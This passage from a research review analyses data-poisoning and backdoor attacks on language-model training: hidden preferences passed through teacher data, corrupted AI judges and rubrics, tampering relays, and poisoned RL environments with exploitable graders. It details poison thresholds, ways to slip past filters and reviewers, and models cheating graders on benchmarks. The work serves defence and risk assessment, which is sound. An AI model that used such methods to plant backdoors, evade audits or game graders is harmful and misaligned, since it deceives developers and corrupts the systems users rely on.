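The researchers tested eleven ways of cleaning the data. One was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Two searched for unusual word frequencies and two used an AI judge. Each of these pairs had an ordinary version and an "oracle" version, in which the defender knew about the attack. The oracle judge received a description of the method, the target and the model that wrote the data. Another method had a model paraphrase every answer, four looked for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

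None of the word searches or judges removed more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they removed clean ones. The same tools did catch every example of a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word. The trained classifier picked the right category out of five only about 30% of the time, which is better than chance. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the other three still had success rates between 34% and 56%.

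These are the success rates on GPT-4.1 Mini after the control, the oracle judge and paraphrasing:

| Target | Random deletion | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut three of the four attacks by half or more on this student. On the larger GPT-4.1, the reduction was smaller for most targets. For Catholicism, for example, the drop was from 64% to 44%. Paraphrasing therefore weakens this kind of poison but does not reliably remove it.

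They then audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Giving the model the start of a sentence to complete, such as one about its loyalties, had mixed results. Direct questions about the model's favourite things worked best. These raised suspicion in every test of the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model.

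A version with a trigger was harder to detect. Gemma-3 rewrote the questions with a hidden leaning towards Reagan and answered them with a hidden leaning towards Catholicism. The researchers mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Students trained on this mix tended to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and much less otherwise. Neither paraphrasing nor the oracle judge prevented this. Direct questions and sentence completion were also much less likely to expose it, since auditors would have to happen to ask about Reagan.

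The study did not formally test human reviewers, so a careful reader might notice something the judges missed. The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning on short answers, and a preference for a country or a religion is much simpler to plant than, for example, a habit of writing insecure code.

### When is a whole dataset poisoned?

By default, the researchers poisoned all of the training data. This matters because Phantom Transfer depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not the number, as their comparison of datasets with 2,000 and 4,000 poisoned examples showed. Even in that comparison, 40% of the data was poisoned, far more than a contractor who writes one answer in a hundred could contribute.

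If a teacher model with a hidden preference writes every answer in a dataset, the whole dataset is poisoned without further effort from the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the teacher, since the researchers created the preference with only a hidden instruction. An employee who can edit the instructions in a data-generation script would have enough access, and so would a vendor that sells a finished dataset. The attacker might not have to delete the answers that reveal the preference either, because the developer's own filters might remove them.

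Large developers that draw on many datasets are less exposed to this than the experiments suggest. A poisoned set of 50,000 answers in a mixture of a million would make up 5% of the data, well below the 40% in the comparison. But post-training often runs in stages, and a developer might use a small dataset alone at the end, for example to make the model more concise. If that dataset were poisoned, no other data would dilute it during that stage.

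Selecting examples for quality can also raise the poisoned share again. Luo and colleagues describe one method, Alpagasus, that matched the original performance with 17% of the data. If a developer cut 100,000 examples to 17,000 in this way and all 1,000 poisoned ones looked good enough to keep, the poisoned share would rise from 1% to almost 6%.

### The route to the teacher

A developer that runs the teacher on its own machines controls its inputs and outputs. One that pays for access may go through a relay, a business that resells access to other companies' models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects the connections on either side of the relay but not the text inside it. The relay's operator can read a request, change its instructions, send it to a cheaper model or edit the answer.

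There is now good evidence that outsiders read such traffic. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the tokens were unique web links and working keys to empty cloud accounts, so any use of them meant someone had read the prompt. None of the three companies knew of the intrusion until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during several short periods in October.

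Some of those prompts had passed through more than one company. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the site anoni.net, explains that a request sent through an aggregator often passes through several relays, each of which sees the full prompt and response. OpenRouter, one such aggregator, reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three providers, withdrew the no-retention label from 125 access points, and found no breach of its own systems.

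Stolen prompts do not themselves poison a dataset, because reading a prompt does not change the answer. They could help an attacker in a smaller way, by revealing which questions a developer asks its teacher model. The designer of an ordinary backdoor would need to know this to choose a trigger that appears in the prompts.

The evidence of altered answers is more mixed. Wu and colleagues compared 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 against the official services. Nine relays, including seven of the ten cheapest, differed from the official services in how accurately they answered knowledge questions. The researchers also screened 3,332 replies to coding and set-up requests for harmful packages, commands and web addresses, and confirmed no tampering. That screen would not have caught a hidden preference like the kind in Phantom Transfer.

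The researchers also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The surplus could come from dishonest or unusual accounting, or from extra instructions that the relay adds to the prompt. The researchers could not tell which. Phantom Transfer needs only such an instruction. Nobody has shown that a relay has used one to poison training data, but a customer would have trouble ruling it out.

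Sometimes the teacher may not be the model the customer paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 access points at unofficial resellers and found that "GPT-5" from two of them resembled GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, both Chinese open-weight models. A developer could test the real GPT-5 thoroughly, find it clean and still train on another model's text. Deliberate tampering has also occurred elsewhere between the model and the customer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found malicious relays that could manipulate the commands of working agents.

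Large developers that generate data with their own models can avoid these risks. Small companies, academic groups and contractors who secretly use a chatbot have more reason to choose a cheap relay, and their datasets may later enter a bigger developer's training mixture.

### Dependence on a few teachers

When many developers use the same teacher, a single successful attack can reach all their models. Phantom Transfer suggests that this can happen even when the students come from different families. A corrupt contractor, by comparison, can affect only their own customers.

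One family of teachers can also appear at several stages of the same pipeline. Alibaba's Qwen models wrote many of Olmo 3's example responses and both responses in its preference pairs. They also scored its chat responses during reinforcement learning. There is no sign that any of these models is poisoned, but if they shared a backdoor, the same trigger could enter at more than one stage. Sanderson and colleagues saw small amounts of poison become effective in that situation. The preference pairs would probably add little, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and a habit shared by the two Qwen models that wrote them would mostly cancel out.

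A developer who uses an open-weight model doesn't have to trust a relay, because they can download the file, check that it matches the published version and run it in-house. They can also look inside the model for signs of tampering, which customers of a closed service cannot do. Other groups can examine the same file and share what they find. But downloading the model gives no assurance about how its maker trained it or who supplied the data. Third parties also publish modified copies of open models, and a developer who uses one must trust whoever modified it as well as the original maker.

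Using several teachers should weaken poisoning attacks like Phantom Transfer by lowering the poison's share of the data. But as with splitting work among suppliers, it does little to stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples, and it gives the developer more teachers to check.

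## Feedback from AI judges instead of human raters

Models now grade many training examples as well as write them. In AI feedback, a model gives the preference or score instead of a human rater, and training uses it in the same formulas as human feedback. An attacker who wanted to flip labels used to have to work as a rater, but with AI feedback they have to influence the judge model or the criteria it applies.

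### From written criteria to a training signal

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the early version of this method. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues gave a model a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had it choose the less harmful of two responses. They then used its choices as a preference dataset to train a reward model in the usual way.

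Many newer recipes skip the reward model. A judge reads each answer and scores it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The marks are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into a weighted average:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

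Here $s_k(y)$ is the rescaled mark of answer $y$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Answer A gives the time, explains how to stop the cooking, and adds a minute for large eggs. Answer B gives the time and one short tip.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct time | 5 | 4 | 4 |
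| Useful detail | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Brevity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.85** |

For DPO, the developer records A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. For GRPO, the two rewards go into the advantage formula. If A and B were the whole group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 even with a reward gap of only 0.05, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation.

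If someone swaps the weights for detail and brevity, B scores 0.90 and A scores 0.85, so the preference reverses. The same happens for every other pair with the same marks, even though nobody has changed an answer or a label.

The AI judge sometimes determines only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric score makes up half of the reward, and separate scores for format, citations and tool use make up the rest.

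### How far judges have replaced raters

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek checks answers with rules and test cases where it can, and no longer trains conventional reward models for other tasks. On those tasks, the model being trained judges its own attempts using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek still uses human annotations, but only a small, varied set.

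Olmo 3 relies on a judge more narrowly, only for chat. Both developers publish their methods, but closed developers may rely on judges more or less than these two do.

### What it took to poison human preferences

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much damage a dishonest rater could do when a model is trained on human ratings. Their attacker writes harmful prompts that contain a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. If the attack works, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests on any subject. They simulated the attack on Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

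The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (about 212), the smaller reward model preferred the safer response in 43% of test pairs with the trigger, down from 73%. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger did not fall, even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

Getting the backdoor into the language model took far more poisoned data. It appeared after PPO only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Either a second pass of PPO or restricting the attack to prompts about murder lowered the requirement to 3%.

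One reason for this resistance is that the attacker can't label the responses the model writes during PPO. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because honest raters often disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers some support. In its tests, halving the reward signal required randomly swapping 16% of labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. But random swaps resemble honest mistakes more than a deliberate attack.

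The 5% figure depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and PPO reused the raters' prompts, including the triggers. Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned data into SFT. They state that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that 5% poison in the preference data had almost no effect unless SFT was poisoned too.

DPO is often described as easier to poison than PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same Anthropic data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose comparisons at random, they needed to poison about 4% to 5% of them, much like with PPO. When they instead chose the pairs that a cleanly trained model separated most sharply, 0.5% was enough. Rando and Tramèr had found that a similar selection barely helped against a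 reward model.

An ordinary rater could not easily make that selection, because it requires a model already trained on the clean data. The best pairs also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with the others. But selection may not always be necessary, since Sanderson and colleagues later succeeded by randomly swapping 1.5% to 2% of pairs on a smaller model. The thresholds aren't directly comparable, because one study rated how harmful the answers were and the other counted how many were harmful.

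Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data even when they selected the most influential pairs.

### What disappears with the raters, and what replaces them

If OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT had shared the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of the comparisons. One dishonest contractor would have controlled enough labels for the random attack on DPO, and two working together would have controlled the 5% needed to attack PPO. They would have had trouble placing a trigger, though, because customers wrote most of the prompts.

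When an AI judge replaces human raters, contractors can no longer poison the data by flipping labels. The developer has to trust the judge model, its training data, and the rubric instead.

There is a good case that AI judges are safer than human raters. A judge's rubric may fit on a page, and a developer can review it, restrict who edits it and record every change. The developer can also rerun the judge on old examples, or have another model score a sample, at much lower cost than asking human raters to repeat their work.

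The drawback of an AI judge is that its errors are consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as biased but low in noise. A flaw in the judge can affect every example it scores, not just the portion that one careless human rater would have marked.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives an example that involved no attacker. A 72-billion-parameter judge gave credit to stock phrases that announce a solution without containing one, and the model being trained learned to produce little else. Such a collapse is easy to see, but if a judge slightly favoured one company's products, the model's answers would still look normal.

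Rubrics can also be long. *MatrixReward* (2026) had one model write three to five criteria for each of 2,560 queries, or between 7,680 and 12,800 criteria in total. Reviewing them at one minute per criterion would take at least 128 hours. The same Qwen model then judged both the training answers and the four final benchmarks, so any bias in it could have raised both the rewards and the test scores.

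### Rubrics that pass review

Even a short rubric can be hard to check by reading it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find rewordings of the rubric that kept a judge accurate on a benchmark but made it less accurate on other questions. The attacker could edit only the rubric and needed small samples of both kinds of question.

The researchers measured how often the judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human preferences. In the worst case for harmlessness, the altered rubrics reduced agreement outside the benchmark from 82.6% to 54.7%, close to chance. In the worst case for helpfulness, agreement fell from 61.9% to 52.4%. The altered rubrics also made two other judge models less accurate. In blind comparisons, human reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals.

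The altered rubric also harmed models trained on its labels. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on labels produced under each rubric and had another model compare the trained models' answers. On harmlessness questions outside the benchmark, the model trained with the altered rubric won only 42% of comparisons. In one example, the rubric treated refusal as the safest choice, and the trained model refused harmless requests.

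Taking a majority vote among three judges helped little, recovering at most 3.7 percentage points, presumably because all three followed the same rubric. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark improved results on helpfulness but did not reduce the 27.9-point loss in harmlessness.

A more promising check is to compare the judge with human labels on the kind of question it will score. When the researchers optimised the rubric for the benchmark alone, accuracy elsewhere moved by less than 5 points, so a much larger fall would be suspicious. A hundred labelled comparisons should be enough to detect a fall of 28 points, but reliably detecting a fall of 9.5 points would take several hundred.

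These attacks made the judge worse on a broad range of questions rather than planting a hidden response to a trigger. A developer might notice the poorer answers without suspecting the rubric.

### Backdoors in the judge itself

Someone could also poison a judge's training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to act as a judge, using 100,000 scored answers, some of which contained a trigger and had inflated scores. They then tested whether the judge gave weak answers containing the trigger the top mark, 5 out of 5.

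The result depended heavily on the attacker's access. With 10% of the data poisoned and a rare word as the trigger, the judge gave these answers the top mark at the following rates:

| What the attacker controls | Top marks |
|---|---|
| The text of some examples, but not their scores | 1% |
| The text and scores of randomly chosen examples, as a dishonest rater might | 25% |
| The text, the scores and the choice of examples | 94% |

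An attacker with full control who poisoned 1% of the data, about 1,000 examples, still got top marks 81% of the time. For the dishonest rater, a trigger based on writing style raised that rate to 85%, but the judge's agreement with a reference model on ordinary answers fell from 43% to 24%.

Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare pairs, cut the attack's success rate from 94% to zero. Further fine-tuning on clean data instead reduced it to 6%. Detection looks less reliable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of attacks on judges.

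Tong and colleagues studied unfair evaluation, in which the attacker only wants inflated scores. To change a student model's behaviour, a backdoored judge would have to score one behaviour above another, because GRPO gives no training signal when all answers to a prompt get the same score. If the trigger had to appear in the student's own answers, a writing style would work better than a rare word, because the student would rarely produce that word by chance.

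AI judges increasingly learn from other models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each example, and the judge trains on the median score. With three models, a single corrupt one can't push the median outside the range of the other two. The median gives no such protection if most of the models share a bias.

### A grader with a second aim

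*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), a study from LASR Labs in London, tested whether poisoned rewards could pass a hidden preference to a student model. The attacker was an insider, either an employee who could edit the data and the grader's instructions or a misaligned model that did the grading. The training was officially meant to make Gemma-3-12B more concise, but the attacker also wanted it to favour turkeys or the United Kingdom.

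The researchers ran GRPO on 500 prompts and replaced some of them with prompts that gave the model a reason to mention the target. The reward had one part that favoured short answers, one that favoured coherent answers, and one that gave +1 for a positive answer about the target, −1 for a negative one and 0 for no mention.

Before training, the model chose the target in about 20% of questions that offered an alternative. An attack counted as successful if this rate passed 40%, or if the model named the target as its favourite more than 20% of the time. The reward attack succeeded with 125 poisoned prompts, 25% of the total. An SFT attack that used an early form of Phantom Transfer needed 7,500 poisoned examples, 75% of the total.

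Scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in all the attacks. A developer would probably notice the drop but might attribute it to the training for brevity.

The researchers then tried to filter out the poisoned prompts before training. The table gives the share that each method removed. For the last row, they used existing prompts about the United Kingdom from a public dataset instead of writing their own.

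| Target and share of prompts poisoned | Random deletion | AI judge | Word frequency | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys, 25% | 7% | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| United Kingdom, 25% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| United Kingdom, existing prompts, 50% | 8% | 23% | 6% | 11% |

Most of the filters wrongly removed no more than 3% of clean prompts, although the AI judge removed 16% in the last case. Filtering weakened the attack more than random deletion did for turkeys but not for the United Kingdom, so the apparent improvement there may have been due to chance variation between training runs.

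Filters tuned on one dataset may also fail on another. When the word-frequency filter was set to flag 10% of unpoisoned prompts, it flagged 78% of an unpoisoned set of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

Filtering prompts also leaves the poisoned grader in place, with fewer chances to reward the hidden aim. In this experiment, reading the grader's instructions would have exposed the attack immediately, because a separate part of the reward did nothing except favour the target. The study therefore shows that rewards can teach two aims at once, but not that an attacker could hide the second aim in a single judge without a reviewer noticing.

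### Narrower access and greater damage

As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 human raters each label an equal share of the data, and that each rater has a 1% chance of being corrupt, as does a single AI judge. The chance of at least one corrupt rater is 33%, and the chance of at least two is 6%. A backdoor that needs 2% of the labels is much more likely with human raters, because one corrupt rater is enough. A backdoor that needs 5% is still about six times as likely with human raters as with the AI judge, provided that the two corrupt raters cooperate.

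AI judges are more exposed than human raters, however, to an attack that uses no trigger and needs 25% of the labels. Ten of the 40 raters would have to cooperate, which is very unlikely, whereas one corrupt judge supplies all the labels. AI judges therefore seem to reduce the number of people who can poison the labels but make each successful attack more harmful, especially if it changes behaviour broadly. They protect developers best against individual raters and least against anyone who edits the rubric or supplies the judge. One attack on a shared judge could also affect several developers, as with a shared teacher.

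Buying tasks that come with their own graders, or training on ratings from users, can undo some of the narrowing. Replacing judges with rules would not remove the risk, because *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through a small amount of poisoned data in training with verifiable rewards.

Attacks on PPO have tended to require poisoning both the language model and its reward model, but in *DeepSeek-V4* one network serves as both. Poison in its SFT data could in principle make the model more likely both to produce a behaviour and to reward it. This is an inference from the design, and testing it would require an experiment with a model that judges itself.

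The largest gap in the experimental evidence is the lack of a test of the full route, from poisoned judge data to a backdoored judge to a student that then goes through the developer's remaining training. Existing studies cover only parts of this route, with students of at most 12 billion parameters. There is also little evidence about production systems. An outsider would need to know how much of the reward at the largest closed developers comes from judges, how many people can change a rubric without a second person's approval, and how often anyone compares the judge's scores with fresh human labels.

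## Reinforcement learning environments bought from outside companies

Developers need tasks for a model to practise on, whether a rule or an AI judge gives the scores, and outside companies now sell them. A purchase usually has three parts. The environment is the simulated workplace, meaning the actions a model can take and the files, applications and settings that determine what those actions do. The task prompt tells the model what to achieve, and the grader scores the result. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of the travel site Airbnb. In a copy of Excel, it might have to build a pivot table, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One copied application can serve hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. Sellers often deliver the environment as a container, a package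 that includes the software and everything it needs to run.

Developers mainly use these products for reinforcement learning. An employee of one seller estimated that demand for this use was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. Developers, especially those that trail the leading labs, also save successful attempts as examples for SFT. Sellers often don't know which use a customer has in mind. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers reuse copied websites to train later models and feed the records of earlier runs into other stages of training. A poisoned environment could therefore affect more than one stage of training and more than one generation of models.

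### Sellers and prices

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialised companies selling environments, in addition to the established labelling firms. Nearly all of the specialised companies had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. A company that small probably has nobody whose main job is security. Investors have kept funding environment sellers since then. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the company's backers, and *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a smaller round in October.

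Barber and Denain collected these prices from their interviews and from earlier reporting:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in one account, often $1 million or more a quarter in another |

Estimates for the whole market are rougher. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That sum covers all kinds of labelling, and the sources give no separate figure for environments.

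### What an attacker could change

Task writers have much more control than human raters, who could only choose between answers written by others, usually to prompts chosen by others. Kourabi and Patel report that contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward signals, so one person may supply all three. Tong and colleagues' experiments on judges suggest that this control could matter a lot, since their attack worked far better when the attacker could also choose which examples to poison.

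Suppose an attacker wants travel agents built on a model to favour one hotel chain. Every part of a simulated booking site offers a way to do it:

| Part | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Task prompt | Word the request so that only the chain's rooms satisfy it |
| Reference answer | Record one of the chain's rooms as correct when another is cheaper |
| Grader | Give extra marks for booking with the chain |
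| Text inside the environment | Plant false reviews or hidden instructions in the listings |
| Software in the container | Make the booking pages of rival hotels fail |

Researchers have begun to study most of these separately. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) combines altered instructions with false reference answers, but it targets the written skills that an agent compiles from experience, not the model's weights. *Bait* (2026) considers customers of a training service who supply, on purpose or by mistake, a reward function that scores harmful answers highly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines planted text that taints the records collected in an environment.

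The grader may also run on another company's servers. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes how such a company, or a go-between, could return false scores or quietly use a cheaper model. It proposes attaching a cryptographic proof that the agreed model produced the score. This would detect a substituted grader but not a bias in the agreed one.

### Damage to the model and damage to the machines

Software in a container runs on the developer's computers, so a malicious program could also try to steal passwords or model weights, or spread to other machines. Like malware in a model file, this is a security problem separate from poisoning. The developer can reduce the risk by scanning the software and running it with no network connection and no access to anything valuable.

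These protections don't stop the model from learning the wrong behavior. A booking site that rewards the wrong hotel will still do so in a sealed container, and a scanner won't flag a web page just because it shows an error. A break-in leads to poisoning only if the intruder uses access to the machines to alter scores or training data.

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

Graders often have unintended loopholes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without showing them the graders' code. On 409 of the tasks (22%), the models earned credit without doing the work. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had such a loophole.

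Coding tests have the same weakness. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models for patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the problem, then compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. The number of known loopholes therefore depends on which model searches for them. Commercial environments may be better or worse than these public ones. The buyers Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to cheating as their most important requirement, and one seller said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

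Some of the bad solutions end up in training data. Rajan checked 873 work records that had passed their tests, from a set used to fine-tune an open coding agent. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. In one, the patch removed the checks for a secure connection and a valid signature from a login service.

That patch got into the data by accident, but it is exactly what an attacker might have wanted there. Sabotage and carelessness can both leave a gap in the tests, and the file doesn't record why the gap is there, so a reviewer has trouble telling them apart. If 220 of 1,000 delivered tasks have accidental loopholes, 20 planted ones raise the total to 240, and a buyer who finds any of them will probably ask for a repair instead of an investigation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes for research so that a program can record every use of one, partly because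 human experts and AI judges reading the records can miss cheating. Rajan cites a related test in which an AI judge identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

A buyer can repair a loophole without knowing whether the supplier left it there on purpose. Zeng and colleagues moved each grader out of the agent's reach, then repeatedly had one model attack it and another patch it. The share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 successfully cheated fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. However, repairing environments doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from selling more of them. This method also only catches ways to score without doing the task, so it would miss an environment that rewards a bad habit in properly completed work.

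### What a faulty grader teaches

A saboteur needs the right kind of error in the grader. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a grader passes a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the chance that it fails a right one. If these chances are the same for all wrong answers and all right ones, the expected score is

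$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $\tilde r$ is the score the grader gives and $r^*$ is the correct one, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With both error rates at 20%, wrong answers score 0.2 on average and right answers 0.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but it still points the right way, so the model learns the intended lesson more slowly. In one study in the survey, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Not every model is so tolerant, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

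The formula no longer applies when the errors depend on something the model can control. In another experiment, a grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Researchers disagree about how much lasting harm natural loopholes do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one position that reinforcement learning tolerates faulty graders and the cheating comes from the original model, and another that training amplifies the cheating. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an experiment that supports the first position, in which leaky tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on fresh problems by only 0.2. The second position is supported by a finding that a trace of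 contaminated data can seed a cheat that reinforcement learning then amplifies. Both can be true, since training can only reward a cheat that the model already tries. *Wrong the Same Way* also found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies as much as 38 points apart, so a buyer cannot judge the danger by counting loopholes.

A missing test may not be enough for an attacker with a specific aim. If a coding task's tests ignore security, secure and insecure solutions both pass and earn the same reward. GRPO then doesn't directly favor the insecure ones, although they may become more common if they are easier to write. To push the model harder toward insecure code, the grader would have to fail some secure solutions. Even this could look like a mistake, because tests often reject good solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard coding tasks in which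 at least 59.4% had tests that did this.

### A backdoor planted with an honest grader

The attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*, published in April 2026, changes only the task prompts, not the grader. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem, a harmful request, and a long set of instructions that also serves as the trigger. The grader checks only the answer to the ordinary problem. The instructions require a model that refuses the harmful request to stop without answering the problem, so a refusal scores 0, while an attempt that complies can score 1 if it solves the problem correctly.

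GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Attempts that comply and solve the problem score above that average, and refusals score below it, so training makes compliance more likely even though the grader makes no mistakes.

The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to between 8,000 and 13,000 clean ones in mathematics, science or coding, for an average poison share of about 2%. They then gave each model harmful requests together with the trigger:

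| Model | Before training | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

Models trained only on the clean tasks stayed between 10.7% and 25.8%, so the trigger's wording alone does not explain the result. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of the clean ones on safety tests and within 1.4 points on their main subject, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the backdoor. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned tasks, as Souly and colleagues had found for SFT.

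The success rates are less alarming than they look, because a request counted as a success if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer. The paper also describes an average rise of 73%, but the results in its table show a rise of about 55 percentage points. An attacker may also gain little from the backdoor. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an existing technique that persuades a model to comply, without any poisoning, succeeded on 62% to 84% of requests across three benchmarks, compared with 59% to 72% for the backdoor alone. A backdoor would be more useful in a model that resists such persuasion, but that model would probably also comply less often in its practice attempts, so training would have less to reward.

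### Would the poisoned tasks pass review?

A buyer would probably detect the attack as tested, because the harmful requests are written in plain language and appear next to school mathematics. If a delivery of 10,000 tasks contains 200 of them, a reviewer who reads 100 tasks at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one, and would be unlikely to mistake it for a normal exercise. A filter for harmful content could check all 10,000. Even if both checks failed, the model's practice attempts would fill with harmful text that anyone monitoring the run could see. The paper also notes that its long trigger is easier to detect than the short ones common in SFT attacks.

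An attacker would have to hide the harmful requests better. A simulated office might contain thousands of emails and documents, and a reviewer who reads only the prompts would miss a request inside one of them. Harmful requests would also stand out less in tasks meant to teach refusal. The study tested neither method, and both might weaken the link between trigger and reward that the attack depends on.

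The attack also needs tasks on which models sometimes comply. To find them, the researchers ran candidate tasks through several Llama models and kept those where a model sometimes complied and solved the problem in the same attempt. Without this check, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. A dishonest seller could run such trials without attracting attention, because honest sellers run similar ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

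Despite these objections, correct grading does not make a task safe. If success requires bad behaviour, an accurate grader will reward it. The behaviour need not be as conspicuous as answering a harmful request, though *Backdoors in RLVR* demonstrates only behaviour of that conspicuous kind and says that its method does not yet suit other aims.

### Comparison with attacks on earlier stages

This is compatible with the argument by Sanderson and colleagues that GRPO resists preference poisoning. That argument concerns swapped preference labels, whereas *Backdoors in RLVR* changes what the model must do to earn a correct score, without swapping any labels.

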